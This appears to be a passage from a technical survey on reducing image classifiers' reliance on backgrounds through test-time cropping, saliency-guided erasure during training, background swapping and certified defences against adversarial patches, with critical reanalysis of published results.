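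A standard test of mask selection would not have revealed this problem. Rubinstein and colleagues measured how often each method ranked an object above a background region in ImageNet photographs with known object positions. The method that used the label scored 90.1%, and the method that didn't use it scored 89.6%. Despite these similar scores, the methods' accuracies on ImageNet-9 differed by 6.6 points, so a user needs to measure the effect on classification directly.

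Another option is to mark the object without erasing anything. AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP, takes the mask as an extra input alongside the unaltered image. With masks chosen without using the label, its accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.2% on ImageNet-9, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 79.8% to 84.7% on Waterbirds. Even with a poorly chosen mask, the rest of the image remains available to the model, which may explain why AlphaCLIP didn't lose accuracy on ImageNet-9. But this requires a model trained to use masks.

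### The classifier's own saliency map or a separate detector

A detector such as OWLv2 locates objects independently of the classifier's mistakes. Bennett and Min's procedure instead uses a saliency map from the classifier that made the error. This is a problem at test time because if the classifier relied on the sky, a good map will highlight the sky without identifying it as background.

Marcinek (2020), in *Reproduction of Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention*, tested a procedure that used only VGG-16's own saliency. For each of the network's five most probable classes, the method found the activations that supported the class and suppressed those that were weak compared with their neighbours. It then added the five maps together and blurred everything outside the highlighted area, which it treated as background. The procedure didn't need the correct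 label, so it could run on new images.

Bennett and Min erased highlighted pixels outside the object, whereas Marcinek kept the highlighted pixels and assumed they covered the object. If a ship is misclassified as a plane because of the sky, the "plane" map would tend to protect the sky from blurring. Using five classes reduces this risk if "ship" is among them, but the combined map may preserve both the ship and the sky.

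Blurring the background of 7,500 ordinary ImageNet photographs lowered VGG-16's top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the network's top five), and stronger blurring lowered it more. On ImageNet-A, top-5 accuracy did not fall, and it rose slightly with the strongest blur. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A also rose slightly, but Marcinek considered the change too small to confirm a general trend.

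Some individual corrections are consistent with interference. In one, VGG-16 labelled a golden retriever "taxi", then labelled it correctly once the blur covered much of the taxi. Marcinek found dozens of such cases, but did not report how often blurring fixed wrong predictions or spoiled correct ones.

Guided Cropping, an intermediate approach, uses a detector to search for the classifier's top guesses. If the correct class is not among them, the detector may miss the right object. RCOR's detector ignores the classifier's guesses. Janouskova and colleagues compared the two methods using CLIP ViT-B/32. Guided Cropping gained 1.05 points on ImageNet and 2.60 on ImageNet-A, while RCOR gained 2.50 and 9.59. The two methods' starting accuracies differed slightly, probably because they used different text prompts, but the gap between their gains on ImageNet-A is much larger than that difference.

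The evidence therefore favours a separate detector combined with the whole image. RCOR improved accuracy modestly on ordinary photographs for several models, and more on images with unusual backgrounds. Marcinek's saliency-guided blurring lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Where do Models go Wrong?* obtained better results from the classifier's own saliency, but used the correct label to compute the map. Saliency is better suited to investigating errors than to deciding what to erase from a new image.

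### Predicting whether masking will help

A user could decide once for a whole collection whether to erase backgrounds, instead of deciding image by image. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested how much the right decision depends on the collection. Their method, MARS, groups a CLIP model's image patches into three clusters, selects one as the object and blacks out the rest. It then classifies the result using only half of the patches, which saves computing time. The table compares its worst-group accuracy (%) with that of FastV, which drops half of the patches without masking any.

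| Images | No change | MARS | FastV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8 | 67.3 | 59.3 |
| UrbanCars | 22.8 | 40.3 | 26.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 79.6 | 64.7 | 75.6 |
| MetaShifts | 86.7 | 52.2 | 87.8 |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5 | 26.3 | 85.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 52.6 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| Caltech101 | 22.2 | 0.0 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet-D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Zawish and Davy report relative changes from +82.5% on UrbanCars (about +77% when calculated from the averages in the table) to −100% on Oxford Pets and Caltech101. In the latter two, each group is a class, so a score of zero means that MARS got every tested image of at least one class wrong. Ordinary accuracy, averaged over the eight collections, fell from 79.9% to 48.2%.

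Masking caused most of the loss on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 65.2% with masking alone and 64.7% with patch dropping as well. The way MARS finds and fills the background probably also matters on ImageNet-9, because Rubinstein and colleagues lost only a few points with a dedicated segmentation program and a grey fill. The two experiments used different measures and differently trained CLIP models, so the comparison is rough. Changing the fill sometimes helped. A greyscale fill turned a relative loss of 17.0% into a gain of 5.9% on CelebA, but only reduced the loss from 63.2% to 50.4% on ImageNet-9.

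To predict whether masking will help, Zawish and Davy propose a test that needs no correct labels. For a sample of images, it compares each patch with a general phrase such as "a photo of a bird":

SIM = average similarity of background patches − average similarity of object patches.

If SIM is positive, the background matches the phrase better than the object does, and masking is recommended. The reasoning is that CLIP may have learned to associate the word "bird", for instance, more consistently with water than with the varied appearance of birds.

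The recommendation was right for seven of the eight collections, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.035. One of the seven is ImageNet-D, where accuracy was zero with and without masking. Excluding it leaves six correct out of seven and raises the probability to 0.063. The recommendation was wrong for MetaShifts, where the recommended masking lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 52.2%.

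A more serious problem is that the researchers' expectations seem to determine the sign of SIM. MARS decides which cluster is the object by comparing the clusters with the same kind of general phrase. If the researchers expect the misleading feature to be in the background, MARS selects the cluster that matches the phrase less well. If they expect it to be part of the object, as in CelebA, MARS selects the one that matches better. Selecting the worse match makes SIM positive almost automatically, and selecting the better match makes it negative. Consistent with this, all six CLIP models gave the same sign on each collection, and the sign was positive for exactly the three collections where Zawish and Davy had expected masking to help.

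The test may therefore add little to an informed guess about where the misleading feature lies. Following its recommendations also gave a lower mean worst-group accuracy (49.4%) than never masking and always using FastV (51.1%). Classifying a few hundred labelled images with and without masking would show more directly whether masking helps.

### A deployment procedure

1. Decide whether the background is legitimate evidence for the labels. If it is, as with fungi, keep the whole image or record the habitat separately.
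2. Collect labelled images that resemble those the classifier will receive, in their natural proportions. Add a separate set with unusual backgrounds, and report the two results separately so that gains on rare cases cannot hide losses on common ones.
3. Try a centre crop and an average over ten crops first. If they bring most of the improvement, there is little reason to add a detector.
4. Run a detector that does not depend on the classifier's guesses, and classify both the crops and the whole image. Use RCOR's rule to choose between the labels, adjusting the weight of the whole image on one half of the labelled images and measuring the result on the other half.
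5. Count fixes and harms separately. To be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 0.34%, a user needs to see no harm at all in about 900 correctly classified images.
6. Run the method in the background for a trial period, recording its labels while continuing to use the original ones. Switch over only if fixes clearly exceed harms.

The trial in step 6 requires checking only the images whose labels change, because accuracy can't change on the others. Suppose the method changes 300 labels out of 10,000, and a person finds that 120 changes corrected an error, 90 introduced one, and 90 replaced one wrong label with another. The net gain is 30 images, or 0.3 percentage points. McNemar's test gives χ² = 30² / 210 ≈ 4.3 and p ≈ 0.04, so even 300 checks provide only moderate evidence of a small gain.

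The following figures are worth monitoring after deployment.

| Figure | How to measure it | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels changed | Record the label with and without the method | A sudden rise may mean that the images or the detector's behaviour have changed |
| Fixes minus harms | Check a random sample of changed labels | Return to the original classifier if the difference is no longer positive |
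| Harm rate for each class | Check a random sample of correct original labels in each class | Turn the method off for classes where harms exceed fixes |
| Worst-group accuracy | Label a sample from each combination of class and background | Investigate if it falls below the original classifier's |
| Images without a clear object | Count images whose highest objectness score is low | Use the whole image for these |
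| Time per image | Measure the detector and every extra classification | Reduce the number of crops if it exceeds the limit |

Extra processing can make a method slower overall even when the final classification takes less computation. In Zawish and Davy's tests, ordinary classification took 15.7 milliseconds per image, while the original version of MARS took 55.2, although it dropped half of the patches. Faster segmentation reduced MARS's time to about 27.5 milliseconds when they processed images in large batches.

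## Erasing salient regions during training

Erasing at test time requires locating the object in every new image, and a wrong mask can spoil a correct prediction. A user can instead change the network once, after which it classifies whole images as usual, without a detector or an object mask. But the change affects every image, including those where the background was helping.

### Hiding what the network relies on most

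Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, proposed the most direct version of this idea:

1. Train a network on the original images in the usual way.
2. Run a variant of Grad-CAM on each training image, for the class that the network predicts.
3. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the map's values, and set every pixel whose value exceeds μ + 2σ to 0.
4. Train the network for one more pass, on the masked images and with a low learning rate.

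The erased images keep their original labels, so the network can lower its loss only by using features it had relied on less. Nobody has to mark the objects or the backgrounds. The extra training has to be brief and use a low learning rate, because higher rates or further passes made the network forget what it had learned first.

MaskTune worked well on a small, compact cue. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained a network to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a blue square in the corner of 99% of the first group's training images and 1% of the second's. In the test images, only the second group had the square. MaskTune reached 98.26% accuracy, while masking a random window instead of the salient region gave 59.06%.

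With two coloured patches, one round of masking raised accuracy on the reversed test from 18.59% to only 24.68%. A second round, which added new masks to the old ones, raised it to 97.01%. The network had apparently switched to the second patch after masking removed the first. A ship classifier could do the same with sky and sea.

On Waterbirds, MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8% to 86.4% and lowered average accuracy from 94.0% to 93.0%. Group DRO, which uses a background label for every training image, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%. These figures come from a version of the dataset that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had corrected by removing pictures whose background photograph already contained a bird and fixing some mislabelled species.

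The MaskTune paper credits its corrections to the dataset with raising the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from the published 60% to 80.8%. Training settings may also have contributed, since *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 74.9% with ordinary training on what appears to be the uncorrected dataset. Of MaskTune's 26-point gain over the published 60%, only the 5.6 points above 80.8% come from MaskTune itself.

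The effect on ImageNet-9, the test with swapped backgrounds, was smaller. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 78.6% on random backgrounds and from 89.8% to 91.1% on backgrounds from the same class, so the background gap narrowed from 14.2 to 12.5 points. Accuracy on the original images fell from 96.3% to 95.6%.

### When the hidden region is the object

MaskTune hides whatever the network uses most, whether or not it is spurious. If a classifier recognises ships by their hulls, MaskTune hides the hulls, and the easiest remaining clue may be the water. The extra training on the masked images could then make the classifier more dependent on the background.

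Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues expect a milder outcome, in which a network that recognized cows by their heads also learns the texture of their skin. On ImageNet, overall accuracy fell from 78.86% to 78.21%. Accuracy rose greatly for some classes, including "crane", which went from 44% to 82%. Since the average fell, the other classes must have lost more in total than these gained.

The threshold creates the opposite problem for wide backgrounds. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a fifth of the values in any map can lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so the mask cannot cover most of a wide sky. Suppose a map gives a value of 4 to each of 43 sky positions and 0 to the other six, as in the invented ship picture. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.3, so the threshold is 6.1 and MaskTune would mask nothing. Lower thresholds would mask the sky, but Asgari Taghanaki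 and colleagues found that lower thresholds removed too much of the typical image.

A more cautious option is to keep both the original and the fine-tuned network and multiply their probabilities. On CIFAR-10, this pair had an error rate of 8.96%, compared with 9.58% for the best earlier method listed. Combining two networks often reduces error even without masking, so masking may not account for all of the improvement.

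### Random and saliency-placed cutouts

Cutout is an older training method that adds copies of each image with a random square erased. Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*, tested whether they could use saliency maps to place the square better. They first trained a ResNet18 without cutout and computed its saliency maps. For "low-saliency" cutout, they placed the square at random among the least salient tenth of possible positions, and for "high-saliency" cutout, among the most salient tenth. They then trained a new network on the original images plus four or eight altered copies of each.

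Their main dataset contains images of malicious programs from 17 families, with each program's bytes drawn as grey pixels. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives accuracy (%) on intact validation images, averaged over three runs. For each kind of cutout, it shows the best result from eight combinations of square size and number of copies.

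| Images | No cutout | Random | Low-saliency | High-saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 72.83 | 71.55 | 71.43 | 70.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.65 | 62.76 | 63.51 | 60.85 |

Training without cutout did best on malware, 1.28 points ahead of random cutout. Low-saliency cutout did best on CIFAR-100, 0.86 points ahead of no cutout. That small gain is probably overstated, because it is the best of eight results and Ebrahimi and colleagues reported no separate test set. The networks trained with cutout also processed five or nine times as many images in each pass.

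Placement mattered more when the squares were large. With four copies and squares covering 30% of each CIFAR-100 image, accuracy was 59.95% with low-saliency cutout, 53.98% with random cutout and 47.26% with high-saliency cutout. On malware images, low-saliency cutout ranged from 0.56 points worse than random cutout to 0.46 points better, which is not a reliable difference. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that a square in a malware image may erase program structure that identifies the family. Malware images also have no object and background in the ordinary sense.

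High-saliency cutout, the method most similar to MaskTune, did worst on both datasets. However, the validation images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment measured how much hiding salient regions hurts performance on ordinary images. It could not have detected an improvement on images with unusual backgrounds.

### Penalising saliency outside the object

If someone has outlined the objects, the training loss can discourage reliance on the background directly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in 2017 in *Right for the Right Reasons*. In simplified form, their loss is

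L = classification loss + λ Σ A(i) g(i)², summed over all pixels i,

where A(i) is 1 for background pixels and 0 for the object, g(i) is the rate at which the network's log probabilities change with pixel i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because gradients describe only tiny changes, a network could satisfy the penalty and still depend on the sky.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, apply the penalty to Grad-CAM maps instead. They scale the map for the correct class to run from 0 to 1, then compute its mean value α inside the object's outline and its mean value β outside. The loss becomes

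L = classification loss + λ (β − α).

If the map averages 0.5 on the sky and 0.3 on the ship, the extra term is 0.2λ, and training lowers it by moving saliency from the sky to the ship. Hundal and colleagues add up the correct-class scores of a batch and obtain all its maps from one backward pass, rather than computing a separate map for every image at every training step, which would be slow. The trained network runs at its normal speed.

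CAMAL had higher mean accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of 18 comparisons, which covered six networks on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. ResNet-18's accuracy rose by 4.0 points on the ultrasound scans, 4.3 on pets and 2.3 on flowers. In the other two comparisons, accuracy fell by 2.6 points for a vision transformer on pets and by 0.4 points for a hybrid network on flowers.

These gains do not show that the networks stopped using the background. Hundal and colleagues also trained networks with rough target regions derived from CLIP instead of the outlines. The resulting maps hardly overlapped the objects, scoring 2% to 13% on a measure where CAMAL scored 34% to 81%. Yet accuracy was about the same, with CAMAL ahead in only nine of 18 comparisons. The main experiments also included no images with swapped backgrounds, which would have tested this more directly.

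### Learning which positions to keep

In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) add small modules to a CNN that mark each position in a feature map "keep" or "discard". The network sets the discarded positions to zero, combines what remains from several layers and classifies the result. They train the modules with the ordinary classification loss and use neither outlines nor a separate saliency map.

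For datasets with misleading backgrounds, Alshami and colleagues add a second term, (r − τ)², where r is the share of positions kept. The target τ starts at 1 and falls gradually to 0.25 or 0.35, so the network learns to work with fewer positions. The masks stay in the network at test time, and the researchers describe the extra computation as moderate.

The table gives results for ConvNeXt-tiny, a modern CNN, and shows the range across four versions of AIM. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracy (%), and the rest are ordinary accuracy. TravelingBirds pairs bird species with backgrounds that change in the test images, and ImageNet100 is a set of ordinary photographs.

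| Images | Without AIM | With AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% of backgrounds match the bird | 81.6 | 90.7–92.7 |
| Waterbirds, 100% match | 39.6 | 73.6–78.1 |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5 | 71.0–77.4 |
| ImageNet100 | 89.2 | 90.1–90.7 |

The gains are large, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. It is less clear why the method works. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network that can use only a few positions will keep the ones that generalise best. But when every waterbird in the training set is on water, the training loss does not favour the bird over the water. Pretraining on ImageNet may have helped the networks recognise birds, and the added layers may also account for some of the improvement.

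Better-placed saliency does not seem to fully explain the gains in accuracy. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, one version of AIM raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 77.1%, while the share of Grad-CAM's values that fell on the bird stayed at 57.2%. CAMAL moved the maps onto the object, but its accuracy hardly differed from that of the CLIP-based alternative. Accuracy on changed backgrounds is therefore a better measure of these methods than the look of the maps.

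### Editing one layer with a few cleaned images

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, correct a trained network without retraining all of it. The user supplies an image containing a known misleading cue and a cleaned copy without it. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute integrated gradients along the path from the image with the cue to the cleaned copy, for every layer.
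2. Use them to pick the layer where an edit should reduce the difference in output most.
3. Change that layer's weights so that the features of the image with the cue produce the same output as those of the cleaned copy.
4. Repeat until the difference is small enough or overall accuracy has fallen by a set limit.

The edit in step 3 replaces the layer's weights W with

W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ,

where k is the layer's input at the cue, C summarises the inputs that the layer normally receives, and Λ is the correction to learn. For another input q, the layer's output changes by Λ (kᵀC⁻¹q). This is large if q resembles the cue and close to zero for most other inputs, so the edit should leave the rest of the network's behaviour largely intact.

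Yang and colleagues added patterns to the images in one class of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also used skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. In the table, the cue's advantage is accuracy on images with the pattern or patch minus accuracy on images without it, in percentage points.

| Images | Cleaned images used | Overall accuracy before | After | Cue's advantage before | After |
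|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 94.00 | 93.99 | 5.58 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 69.04 | 68.94 | 10.41 | 2.08 |
| Skin lesions | 10 | 79.00 | 80.00 | 26.00 | 1.50 |

A single cleaned image reduced the advantage to 1.86 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.17 on ImageNet, but lowered overall accuracy by 1.1 and 1.5 points respectively. On skin lesions, accuracy on images with patches fell from 87.5% to 62.5%, while accuracy on images without them barely changed. The edit removed the advantage the network got from the patches but did not make it better at recognising lesions.

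A penalty on integrated gradients did much worse in another of their tests, which used handwritten digits with an empty block above or below. The penalty lowered accuracy from 99.17% to 94.14% and reduced a measure of reliance on the empty block from 3.597 to only 3.417. Editing with one cleaned image kept accuracy at 99.03% and reduced the measure to 2.417. The penalty is designed to make saliency maps stable and does not target a marked region, so its failure is only weak evidence against CAMAL.

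Editing is attractive when the cue is known and easy to paint out. The edited copy of a photo showing a ship under a wide sky would need a whole new background. Yang and colleagues' main experiments cover only compact cues.

### Replacing the background

Training on swapped backgrounds removes the correlation between object and background without a saliency map. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-9 objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Its accuracy rose by 17.3 points on test images with random backgrounds but fell on the original photographs.

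*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) avoids that loss. It cuts the object out of each ImageNet picture with a segmentation program prompted with the class name, then fills the hole with an inpainting model. During training, it pastes each object onto a random filled background, at a random position and in varying sizes, and mixes in unaltered photographs in a proportion that changes as training goes on.

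These details greatly affected accuracy. The figures below are ImageNet accuracy (%) for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, as Nauen and colleagues added components one at a time.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 79.1 |
| Objects of varying size pasted onto photographs that still contain their own objects | 43.0 |
| The same, but with the original objects removed and filled in | 68.7 |
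| The same, with unaltered photographs mixed in | 81.2 |

A network trained only on pasted pictures scored more than 10 points lower than one trained the ordinary way, but adding unaltered photographs raised its score above that of ordinary training. A lack of unaltered photographs may therefore explain much of the drop that Xiao and colleagues saw.

The full ForAug method raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 78.3% to 78.8% for ResNet-50 and from 77.6% to 81.1% for ViT-B, a larger transformer. It did not improve accuracy for a transformer of the same size trained with a stronger set of standard image alterations. ForAug also narrowed the accuracy gap between images with usual and unusual backgrounds on ImageNet-9 and CounterAnimal, mostly by improving accuracy on the unusual ones.

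ForAug also changes the object's size and position, but the choice of background affects accuracy too. On a smaller version of ImageNet, ViT-S reached 69.9% accuracy when each object went back onto its own filled-in background, 75.5% with backgrounds from the same class and 77.5% with backgrounds from any class. Preparing ImageNet took nearly 30 hours on eight GPUs, about twice as long as training ViT-B once. Pasting objects onto backgrounds during training added only about 1% to the time per step.

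Roder and Schweighofer designed a version for images that a general segmentation program may not handle. One person spent just over four hours marking the bird in each of 287 Waterbirds images on a coarse grid of 16 by 16 squares. A small network learned from these masks to separate birds from backgrounds in the remaining images. The classifier then trained on birds pasted onto inpainted backgrounds.

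They compared this with several methods that need other kinds of labels. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a set with equal numbers of images from each combination of bird and background. A method by Chang and colleagues uses an exact outline of every bird. The table gives ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy (%) after training on all of Waterbirds and after training only on birds with matching backgrounds.

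| Method | Extra labels | All training images | No mismatched birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | background of every image | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| DFR | background, for a balanced set | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Chang and colleagues | outline of every bird | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| Background swapping | 287 rough masks | 93.0 | 92.2 |

Group DRO and DFR give more weight to rare combinations, which doesn't help when a combination has no examples. Background swapping creates the missing combinations. It also raised average accuracy on the full dataset from 93.6% to 95.0%.

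Waterbirds suits this method unusually well because its test images are birds pasted onto backgrounds. Results were more mixed on Spawrious, a dataset of synthetic dog images. On one of the easier tasks, worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with swapping and 89.1% without. On one of the hardest, swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%, but CLIP reached 79.9% without training on the dataset.

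In both swapping studies, including some background with the object did little harm, while cutting off part of the object lowered accuracy sharply, so masks should be generous. The choice of fill mattered less than it does when erasing at test time. Roder and Schweighofer lost only about two points when they replaced the inpainting model with a simple fill such as the image's average colour.

### Choosing a method

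The choice depends mainly on what labels are available and whether the user can retrain the network.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining is possible, with class labels only | MaskTune for a compact cue, or AIM if the architecture can change | MaskTune may hide the object and increase reliance on the background |
| Someone can mark a few hundred images | Background swapping, with unaltered photographs mixed in | Masks that cut off part of the object |
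| Outlines exist for every image, or a segmentation program can produce them | ForAug, or CAMAL if pasted images are unsuitable | With CAMAL, better-looking maps without more robust predictions |
| Every image has a background label, and every combination of class and background occurs | DFR or group DRO | Failure on combinations missing from the training set |
| Full retraining is too expensive, but the cue is known and easy to remove | Editing one layer with 1 to 20 cleaned images | Other cues remain |
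| The weights cannot be changed | Cropping at test time | Harm to correct predictions |
| The background is legitimate evidence, as with fungi | None of these | Loss of useful information |

CIFAR-10, the dataset Bennett and Min used for their networks, has only class labels, but a few hours of marking the objects in its images would probably be enough to try background swapping. The low resolution does not necessarily rule this out, since ForAug raised a ResNet18's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100, whose images are also 32 by 32 pixels.

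## Erasing misleading regions that an attacker has added

An adversarial patch is a small region, printed as a sticker or pasted into an image file, designed to make a classifier give a wrong label. *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) describes one that makes ImageNet classifiers label images "toaster". It fooled them on over 90% of images when it covered a tenth of the picture. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) describes patches that fooled Inception v3 while covering only 2% of the pixels and not touching the main object.

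Saliency-guided erasure looks well suited to removing adversarial patches. A patch is compact, so one small mask can cover it. It has to outweigh the rest of the image, so it should dominate the saliency map. It carries no information about the object, so erasing it should lose no useful information.

### Finding the attack with a saliency map

Kao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*, used saliency maps to correct a different kind of attack, which changes the whole image too slightly for people to notice. Their first method finds the region that supports the wrong label with a version of Grad-CAM based on integrated gradients, then replaces a random share of its pixels with blurred ones. Their second adapts a method called iGOS, which searches for a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The corrected image is

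x′ = M × x + (1 − M) × (blurred x),

and the search adjusts M to lower the score of the wrong class.

On 15 ImageNet classes and seven kinds of attack, the Grad-CAM method corrected 44% to 75% of the attacked images and iGOS corrected 50% to 87%. Adding JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, raised iGOS's range to 73% to 98%. An autoencoder, a network that redraws the whole image without any saliency map, corrected 64% to 71% and beat the Grad-CAM method on six of the seven attacks, so the Grad-CAM map seems to have added little. Kao and colleagues assumed a perfect detector that sends only attacked images to be corrected, so they did not measure how often correction harms unattacked images.

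Hayes had already applied the idea to patches, without assuming a detector:

1. Compute a saliency map for the predicted label.
2. Keep the pixels above a threshold and close small holes between them.
3. Discard any region too small to be a patch.
4. Black out the remaining regions and classify the image again.

The table shows how often erasing the misleading regions restored the correct label for VGG-19 under one of the LaVAN attacks. For comparison, the last column gives results when the defence was given the patch's location and filled that area in from the surrounding pixels.

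| Share of the image covered by the patch | Located by saliency map | Location known |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| 5% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| 10% | 67.2% | 88.0% |
| 25% | 15.3% | 68.5% |

The saliency map worked almost perfectly for small patches and poorly for large ones. Knowing the patch's location helped, but the CNN still misclassified nearly a third of the images with the largest patches, probably because the patch had covered too much of the object.

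The defence did worse against weaker attacks. When patches covered 2% of the image and the attacker stopped as soon as the label changed, instead of continuing until the classifier was confident, the defence corrected only 63% of images. Hayes attributes this to the defence's reliance on strong gradients. In many natural errors, the classifier also favours the wrong label only slightly, so these errors may not produce a dense cluster in the saliency map either.

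The defence also lowered VGG-19's accuracy on clean images from 74.2% to 65.4%, spoiling at least 12% of its correct predictions. Even if the defence restored 98% of the labels that patches had changed, roughly one in nine incoming images would have to carry a patch before it improved overall accuracy. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) notes that the real object can also be highly active in the map, which may partly explain the lower accuracy on clean images.

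### Why the attacked model's own map is a weak guide

The label and the saliency map depend on the same network and the same pixels, so an attacker who controls some of those pixels can influence both. An attacker who knows that the defence looks for a dense cluster of salient pixels can aim for a wrong label without producing such a cluster. Hayes tested this by letting the attacker spread the same number of altered pixels across the whole image, and the share of corrected labels fell from 98.0% to 4.6%.

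The defence assumes that the attack is compact, so spreading the pixels out undermines it, but it also fails when the attacker is confined to a patch. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested it against square patches in the corners of ImageNet photographs. Depending on patch size, accuracy was 45% to 56% when the attacker ignored the defence and 5% to 13% when the attacker took it into account. With a second defence, which smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, accuracy fell from 71–78% to 3–14%. The second defence uses no saliency map, so the weakness isn't specific to saliency maps. Attackers can try to evade any rule that detects a patch by its appearance or effect.

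Testing a defence against one attack gives only an upper limit on its accuracy, because a better attack may lower it. Chiang and colleagues therefore built the first defence with a certified accuracy against patches. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a defence provably labels correctly against every attack within stated limits, such as one square patch of a given size. Their method calculates the range of values each layer of the network could produce, whatever values the patch's pixels take. It needed too much computation for ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it certified only 30.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture.

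### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid having to find the patch. Their defence tries masks all over the image, spaced so that at least one must cover the whole patch wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 2% of the area, six mask positions along each side give s = 33 and m = 64. The full set has 36 masks.

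The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every second mask in turn. If the label stays the same throughout, return it.
3. If no label passes this test, return the majority label from the first round.

Now suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. No patch of the stated size can then make the defence return a wrong label:

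- In step 1, the mask that covers the patch gives the correct label, so the 36 labels cannot all agree on a wrong one.
- In step 2, a wrong label cannot survive, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the correct label.
- In step 3, the majority cannot be wrong, because the mask that covers the patch would then have been in the minority. Its label would have stayed correct under every second mask, and step 2 would have returned it.

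The guarantee holds regardless of what the patch contains or what the attacker knows. Checking it requires the correct label, however, so certified accuracy measures performance on a test set and does not guarantee a correct prediction for any particular new photograph.

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. It loses much less clean accuracy than the saliency defence because the model usually makes the same prediction under every mask when the image is clean. But trying so many masks is slow, taking 672 milliseconds per image. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

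The earlier *PatchGuard* (2020) limits the damage inside the network. It uses a CNN such as BagNet, in which the output at each position depends on only a small region of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few positions. It then masks suspicious positions before adding up the evidence. Using such small regions limited clean accuracy to 54.6%, and certified accuracy was 26.0%.

### Patch defences in 2025 and 2026

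Recent defences still rely on masks at fixed positions, and mostly try to reduce computation or extend the guarantees. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masking in which exactly six masks cover any possible patch. If the predicted labels disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly six times. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. The table gives ImageNet accuracy (%) with a patch covering 2% of the image.

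| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| CertMask | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 |

CertMask has the highest figures, but its guarantee is less clear than PatchCleanser's. The theorems in the main text prove that the masks cover every possible patch, but do not address an attacker who makes a wrong label also appear exactly six times. The saving in computation is also uncertain, because the paper's formula requires at least 1,176 masks for a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, whereas PatchCleanser classifies at most 666 masked versions of an image.

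MRCert certifies fewer clean images but can certify a new image that may already contain a patch. It checks whether the label stays the same under combinations of up to four masks, so it does not need the correct label. If the image contains at most one patch of the stated size, the certificate guarantees that the defence would have given the same label without the patch. In a test with real 16-pixel patches, MRCert corrected and certified 35.1% of the images that the unprotected model got wrong, while PatchCURE could not certify any of them.

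Other recent work extends certification to related tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers classifiers that give one image several labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies defences that detect a patch without having to restore the correct label. On ImageNet, these defences' guaranteed detection rates were close to their success rates against real attacks.

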